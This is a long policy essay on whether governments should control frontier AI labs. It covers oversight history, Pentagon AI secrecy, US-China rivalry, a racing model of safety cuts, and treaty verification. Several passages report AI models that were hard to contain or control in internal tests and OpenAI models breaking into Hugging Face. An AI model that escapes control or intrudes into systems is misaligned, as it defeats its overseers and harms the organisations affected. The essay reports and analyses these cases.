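The NSA tried to restrain civilian research in cryptography in the 1970s and mostly failed. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The agency had faced little competition in code-making until then, and it feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break.

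In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned an engineering society that papers at its next conference might violate arms export rules. He wrote as a private member, and the agency denied asking him to. Stanford's lawyers were concerned, so Hellman presented two graduate students' work himself, because a tenured professor could better withstand a long court case. The next year the NSA obtained secrecy orders against a computer scientist in Wisconsin and a group in Seattle that had invented a telephone scrambler. Both cases reached the newspapers, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

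Funding was a subtler form of pressure. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA code, that the NSA wanted to pay for part of his research. Adleman objected because he feared the NSA could then classify his results.

The two sides settled on a voluntary arrangement. From 1981, researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but not require them. Open research survived, and its results now protect most online payments. British government mathematicians had discovered the same basic method a few years before Diffie and Hellman, but their agency kept it secret until 1997, so the public got almost no benefit from their work.

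The government lost the argument over papers but kept strict export controls on encryption software until about 2000. The Fable 5 directive of June 2026 likewise restricted who could use a model but not what researchers could write about it.

AI labs are also less likely than universities to fight for openness. The cryptographers' careers depended on publishing, and their universities had little to gain from keeping their work secret. A frontier lab already hides its best methods from rivals, so if the government asked it to publish less, it might object to the paperwork but would have little commercial reason to refuse.

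### Who watches military AI?

Congress once had a very powerful committee for overseeing a secret technology. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, set up in 1946, had nine members from each house. By law the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". It handled all legislation on atomic energy, and it could block some decisions while they were still pending. (The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not give itself vetoes of that kind.)

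The committee mostly used its power to expand the program. Whichever party was in charge, it pressed for more nuclear material and more weapons. When President Nixon's advisers were planning the Environmental Protection Agency, the committee resisted letting the new agency interfere with nuclear power. Other members of Congress lacked the information to challenge it. The committee's knowledge didn't reach the public either. Hanford's neighbors still knew nothing about the 1949 release when Congress abolished the committee in 1977, nearly 28 years after the release.

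Military AI has the opposite problem, because nobody in Congress has comparable power over it. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) found that the Pentagon often hides even basic facts from Congress and the public, including which types of AI it is adopting, whether they work and whether their use follows the laws of war. A 2024 presidential memorandum told agencies to list their riskiest uses of AI but did not require them to give Congress the list. Some members presumably know more from classified briefings than Toh and Ayoub could find in public records.

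The Pentagon's internal checks look weak as well. Its rules require senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development. In 2019 it disclosed that no weapon had yet required this review, and in 2023 it would not say whether that was still true. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons.

Commercial secrecy makes oversight harder still. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls military AI a "double black box", because nobody can fully explain what a model does and national security rules hide how the military uses it. Toh and Ayoub add the supplier's trade secrets as a third black box. The contract papers that The Intercept won in its lawsuit show that the companies had agreed to supply new items under later versions of the contracts, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing both military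 secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

The supplier may not know how the military uses its tools either. An American airstrike on the first day of the Iran war killed 120 schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, he said he did not know.

The labs' first Pentagon deals were "other transaction agreements", which are especially hard to track. Spending through them grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. The Pentagon sends Congress an annual list, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the list is not public and that the main federal spending database does not cover these agreements. In 2021 and 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had or what they were worth. Government auditors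 were still finding gaps in the data in September 2025.

There is a decent case for these agreements, because a company that makes less than 1 percent of its revenue from the Pentagon will not rebuild its accounting system to win a contract. That is a reason to excuse the company from detailed cost reports, but it does not explain why the public cannot see a list of the deals.

Chen, Park and Pasternack (2025) argue in *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech* that companies closely tied to national security find it easier to escape oversight in general. They offer little evidence that this has happened yet. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests the opposite, since it led to a public trial record with more detail about military AI than any official report.

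### Power without a vote

Washington's main arrangements with the AI labs in 2026 did not require a vote in Congress, so Congress lacked the leverage that Parliament had when English kings needed its vote for taxes. Investors paid for the models, President Trump set up early government access by executive order, and the companies signed the September accord voluntarily. Congress does vote on the Pentagon's budget, but AI is a small part of it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted about $5.8 billion for nine notable AI firms in the last fiscal year, or roughly 0.6 percent of the budget. Few members would hold up a trillion-dollar budget to learn more about an item of that size.

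Paying for a technology does not guarantee oversight, though. Congress paid for the entire Manhattan Project, and hardly any of its members knew what the money was for. Congress can also demand information about things it has not specifically funded. Since 2025, for example, it has required the Pentagon to report any waiver of the review of an autonomous weapon. The main effect of private funding on oversight is that officials no longer have to ask Congress for the money, so legislators now have to seek information on their own initiative.

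### What the labs keep to themselves

Private labs' secrets may matter as much as the Pentagon's. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest ones could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

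Holding back a dangerous model may be the responsible choice, but it removes most of the outside checks, because customers and independent researchers cannot test the model. The government's voluntary framework gives officials access before a developer shares a model with other partners, so officials might never see a model that a lab never shares. The lab can still use that model to help build the next one.

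OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October raised the related question of what employees may tell outsiders. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

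The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

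Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers sent to METR. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule and still frighten its other employees. The case shows how much an outside evaluator depends on the lab's permission. If METR can learn only what the lab approves, its reports are less independent than they look.

State control would probably make the labs more open to a few officials and less open to everyone else. Inspectors general and congressional committees have the right to question government programs, while private labs have no standing duty to answer to them. But Axios got its story because employees were willing to talk, and employees who described a classified model to a reporter could go to prison. Companies with public shareholders must also disclose serious risks to investors, as Anthropic did in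 its prospectus, while a secret government program does not have to.

### What Congress could change in 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They cannot pass a law without President Trump's signature unless two thirds of each house vote to override his veto. But committee chairs don't need his approval to hold hearings, issue subpoenas or ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. Toh and Ayoub want the armed services committees to request a review of how the Pentagon protects privacy and civil rights when it uses AI.

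Congress may find a lab easier to investigate than the Pentagon. The executive branch can resist a subpoena by claiming executive privilege, which a private company cannot do by itself. A committee could ask OpenAI and Anthropic directly about their unreleased models, and ask OpenAI for the records behind the dismissals. But if a company refused, the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and an administration on good terms with the labs might decline to.

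Some changes need legislation, and the easiest route is probably the annual defense bill, which presidents are usually reluctant to veto. Toh and Ayoub support building on a bill by Senator Peter Welch that would require yearly reports on the risks of military AI. They also want suppliers to certify their costs on contracts above $750,000. Congress raised the threshold for certification to $10 million in 2025. Lowering it would do little about the labs' first deals, because those were other transaction agreements, which are exempt. Publishing the list of those agreements would be more useful, and easier because the Pentagon already has to compile it.

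Congress also needs people who can understand the answers. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and members now rely heavily on experts from the industry they are supposed to oversee. Toh and Ayoub propose a new group of scientists and engineers on the congressional staff.

A new joint committee for AI would be attractive, especially if agencies had the same duty to keep it "fully and currently informed" that they had to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It would need safeguards against becoming an advocate for the program, as the earlier committee did. Congress could rotate the members, leave the AI budget to other committees and require an unclassified report every year. The report would matter most, because voters and the rest of Congress could use it to notice if the committee was losing its independence.

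## How would rival states respond?

When a government hides what an AI lab does for it, foreign governments have to guess, and they will probably assume the work is dangerous. Suppose the Pentagon moves a lab's work onto classified networks only to protect its model from spies. Officials in Beijing can see that the lab's engineers have security clearances and that it publishes less than it used to, but they can't see why. A weapons program would look the same, so Beijing's cautious response is to tie Chinese labs more closely to the state, which then alarms Washington.

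The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. One state takes steps to feel safer, others feel less safe and respond, and everyone may end up worse off. The pattern is old in Europe, where, as Tilly described, competing states gradually adopted whichever form of state was best at war. Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in the 1970s, thought the dilemma was worst when attack was easier than defense and nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A model that finds flaws in software is very hard to classify this way because it can help repair the flaws or exploit them, and the NSA does both.

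The Cairo Review finds that China and the United States are already misreading each other. Chinese analysts take the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will override a company's values once its model matters strategically. American analysts often treat Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. The article also blames lab leaders who compare AI to nuclear weapons, because Chinese officials who think the labs and the US government work together take such comparisons as statements of American policy. It is especially critical of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argues both that advanced AI needs strict safeguards and that democracies must stay ahead of China. Both claims may be true, but a Chinese official cannot easily tell whether a new American rule is meant to make AI safer or to keep democracies ahead of China.

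The Chinese army's use of a lab's models does not necessarily mean that the lab works with the army. The Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) reports that models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek support some of the army's experiments with autonomous drones. The Cairo Review reports no known evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work. Both can be right, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and the army can download them without the company's help.

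### The racing model

How much caution might such a rivalry cost? Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of

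c − s

wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two bitter rivals (e = 1) with µ = 1 are both completely safe, and neither knows how capable either team is, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to about 0.54 (0.595 × 0.9), so it gains from the cut. The other team follows, and they keep undercutting each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25. They stop there because a further cut to 0.4 would lower the payoff of the team that made it to about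 0.24 (0.595 × 0.4). The chance of disaster is now 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed completely safe.

The general result comes from the same balance. A small cut in safety, δ, raises a team's chance of winning by about δ/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of δ in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), so

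Risk of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

as long as µ is smaller than e × n. Otherwise nobody cuts corners and the risk is zero. The table applies this formula, and the model's two other formulas for better-informed teams, with µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
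| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility raise the risk of disaster, and so, more surprisingly, does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble. When all the capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to move fast enough to discourage the runner-up, so its safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between the teams. Against a bitter rival, where enmity is 1, a lead of 0.6 leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance.

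Nobody knows the real values of µ or e, so these percentages are only illustrations. When µ is high, skill matters much more than recklessness, and the risk falls in every case. Extra teams can even lower the risk further. With µ = 5, e = 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats four others.

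### Would one national project be safer?

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which is an argument for a government project. If four American labs merged into one team facing one Chinese team, the number of teams (n) would fall from five to two. With maximum enmity between teams (e = 1) and no information about capabilities, the risk of disaster in the model would drop from 80 to 50 percent.

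But the risk in that case depends on e × n, so extra hostility can cancel the benefit. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 produce the same 50 percent risk as two national projects with an enmity of 1. OpenAI would hate to lose to Google, but it presumably wouldn't see that as being as bad as a catastrophe. The security dilemma is a good reason to expect hostility to rise under government control, since a government project looks much more like a weapons program than several companies selling subscriptions do.

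A national project would also hide its progress, which can raise or lower the risk in the model. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 0.5, moving from public to private capabilities raises the risk from 42 to 56 percent. For two bitter rivals with µ = 3, the same change lowers it from 30 to 15 percent. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

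The model leaves out several important factors. It assumes one race with one winner, and that only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when no one had won the race. It also assumes that teams cannot steal each other's work, that states cannot attack rivals' projects, and that every team dislikes every other team equally. A merged team in the model is no more capable on average than any single lab, but in practice pooling chips and researchers might give it a lead long enough to slow down, as Aschenbrenner hopes. The model is therefore more useful for seeing whether each factor raises or lowers the danger than for estimating how large the danger is.

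### How China steers its labs

The Cairo Review describes China's approach to its AI labs as "state steering". The companies mostly stay private, but they must register their models and comply with data rules and security reviews. State-owned companies build large computing platforms and partner with the labs. The government also sets technical standards and plans to buy computing services, and its latest five-year plan includes national monitoring and allocation of computing power. Because the government already has so many other ways to influence the labs, the Cairo Review calls the common American assumption that Beijing could take them over overnight partly true but misleading. Bego adds that the state, including the army, is an important early customer for new firms.

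If Beijing seized a lab, it could destroy what makes the lab valuable. Chinese AI depends on young engineers, open research, paying customers and fierce competition between companies in several cities. A nationalized lab that lost its best people and had to answer to a bureaucracy could fall behind even with first claim on the state's chips. Chinese policy documents emphasize attracting talent and supporting private firms, which suggests that officials know this. jhallard describes much the same difficulty for the Pentagon, but Beijing has less need to take the risk. The more likely danger in China is that state steering gradually becomes so heavy that it discourages experiments.

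The Cairo Review lists several events that might change Beijing's mind, including a crisis over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, or an American breakthrough while China still relied on companies that resisted its guidance. Even then, the Review predicts that Beijing would tighten licensing, compel government access and limit foreign use before any formal seizure.

Events later in 2026 fit this forecast fairly well. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that companies could not export the core technology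 of large models trained on sensitive national data, or AI agents designed for national defense. The state could also restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights.

The proposal would still allow most exports. Foreigners could use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and companies would get simplified licenses to publish weights. But exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day of the announcement, a month before public consultation closed. Within a week, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion the same week from the internet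 company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Private investors were therefore still funding model development as the government gained some say over where models go.

An analyst quoted by Chan sees China's expanded export controls partly as a response to Western restrictions. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-linked Global Times, quotes experts who call such updates routine for a country that now exports technology as well as importing it. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software by itself. All of these motives may have played a part. The clearest sign of a security dilemma is AsiaOne's report that the hacking skill of models like Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

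In November the US Commerce Department introduced another rule affecting Chinese developers, while American labs clamped down on methods those developers had long relied on. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the combined effect as severe. If it is, Chinese labs will need more government help, which usually comes with more direction from Beijing.

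### Countries without a frontier lab

Most governments have no frontier lab to bring closer to the state. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defense, and that the Fable 5 restriction in June showed how quickly a foreign government can cut off that access. The French president warned afterwards that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

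Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. China also built its own system, and Russia revived an older one.

Copying frontier AI is much harder than copying GPS, because the cost keeps rising. Since 2020, the cost of a leading training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year. The European Union plans four or five large computing centers with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than a single SpaceX site, Colossus 2, which already has about 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The United Arab Emirates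 has reportedly invested $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still depends on American chips, and to get them it accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China.

Older capabilities get cheaper quickly, so a determined state can always build a model as capable as last year's. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most countries against trying to train frontier models. A country can instead spend tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars on data centers that run other people's models for its government and essential services. They also suggest using suppliers from both producer countries and negotiating guarantees of access like those that allies seek for energy and weapons.

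Bego is more hopeful about smaller powers and expects military money to help them. Investors put $7.7 billion into American and European defense startups between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. European Union members spent about €381 billion on defense in 2025, nearly double what they spent ten years earlier. Ukraine has turned its wartime experience with drones into an industry that others want to learn from, and South Korea and Israel have built export businesses out of their own security needs. Bego thinks such spending could support wider AI industries, much as Cold War contracts helped Silicon Valley.

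That is plausible for drones and battlefield software, but those are very different from frontier models. Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in one private round in May 2026, more than eight times what all those startups raised in ten months. Bego's argument is stronger if the race shifts from building the best model to finding uses for cheaper ones, which she thinks might happen if investors lose patience with the labs.

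She also warns that as AI companies and armies grow closer, foreign customers may worry that the companies' products serve their home government's aims. The International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor reportedly lost access to email in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions. Governments that fear similar treatment will favor suppliers at home or in friendly countries, and the market could split into rival political blocs whose systems don't work together.

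### Why American control helps Chinese models

A government that wants a model no one else can switch off needs an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are published, and Chinese companies now make the best of these. Once the government has stored a copy and has the chips to run it, the US Commerce Department cannot cut off its access. The Cairo Review argues that each American intervention in a release therefore makes Chinese models more attractive abroad, even if they are somewhat worse. Tighter control meant to preserve America's lead could end up helping China, its main competitor.

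The gap in quality is no longer prohibitive. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. British and American government testers tried it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten tries. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished six or seven times. A country that used K3 for defense would be behind the best attackers, but far better off than with no model.

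Open weights reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers but don't end it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3, so many users would have to rent it from a cloud company, whose service a government can restrict. Another drawback is that users can remove the safeguards. In July, Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing's October proposal could limit exports of future models as large as K3. A country that relies on both producers might be cut off by both and left with only the weights it had already stored.

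### Does state control make an agreement easier?

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but their agreements so far don't limit what either side may build. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

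Some people think state control would make real limits easier to agree on, because a government can promise only what it can deliver. If a treaty required a pause in training, an American president would now have to persuade several companies or ask Congress for a law, whereas a president who ran the labs could order it. There would also be fewer parties to satisfy.

The racing model shows why both sides might want such a deal and why a promise wouldn't be enough. In the two-team example, each team would double its expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5, if both agreed to complete safety. But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its expected payoff to 0.54, so each would need to check on the other.

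State control makes that checking harder. A foreign government can learn a lot about a commercial lab from its customers, investors and employees, but a classified project would cut off most of these sources. Running a program also gives a government the power to cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous program, much of it inside an organization that claimed to make civilian medicines.

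Rival states can sometimes verify agreements about closely guarded weapons. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles. AI models would be harder to count than missiles because a model's weights fit on a few disks. Inspectors could find a large data center fairly easily, but they would then have to establish what its chips were doing, and a government that used the same building for intelligence work would be very reluctant to let them in.

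The case against state control seems stronger, because governments can bind companies they don't run. The Chemical Weapons Convention has opened private chemical plants to international inspectors since 1997. An AI treaty would need something comparable, including a law that let officials stop a training run, and American officials don't clearly have that power. Giving the state more authority than it has today would concede part of the case for state control, but it wouldn't require the government to own the labs or move their work onto classified networks.

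Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested an international body for AI, modeled on the nuclear inspection agency and possibly including China. The Cairo Review proposes talks on a short list of subjects, such as testing for dangerous abilities, protecting weights and giving notice before the release of models with high cyber or biological risks. In its view, the best realistic result is a few narrow understandings about catastrophic risks while the competition continues, because American politicians would attack any offer to share even a defensive version of Mythos, and Chinese officials suspect that safety rules are a form of containment.
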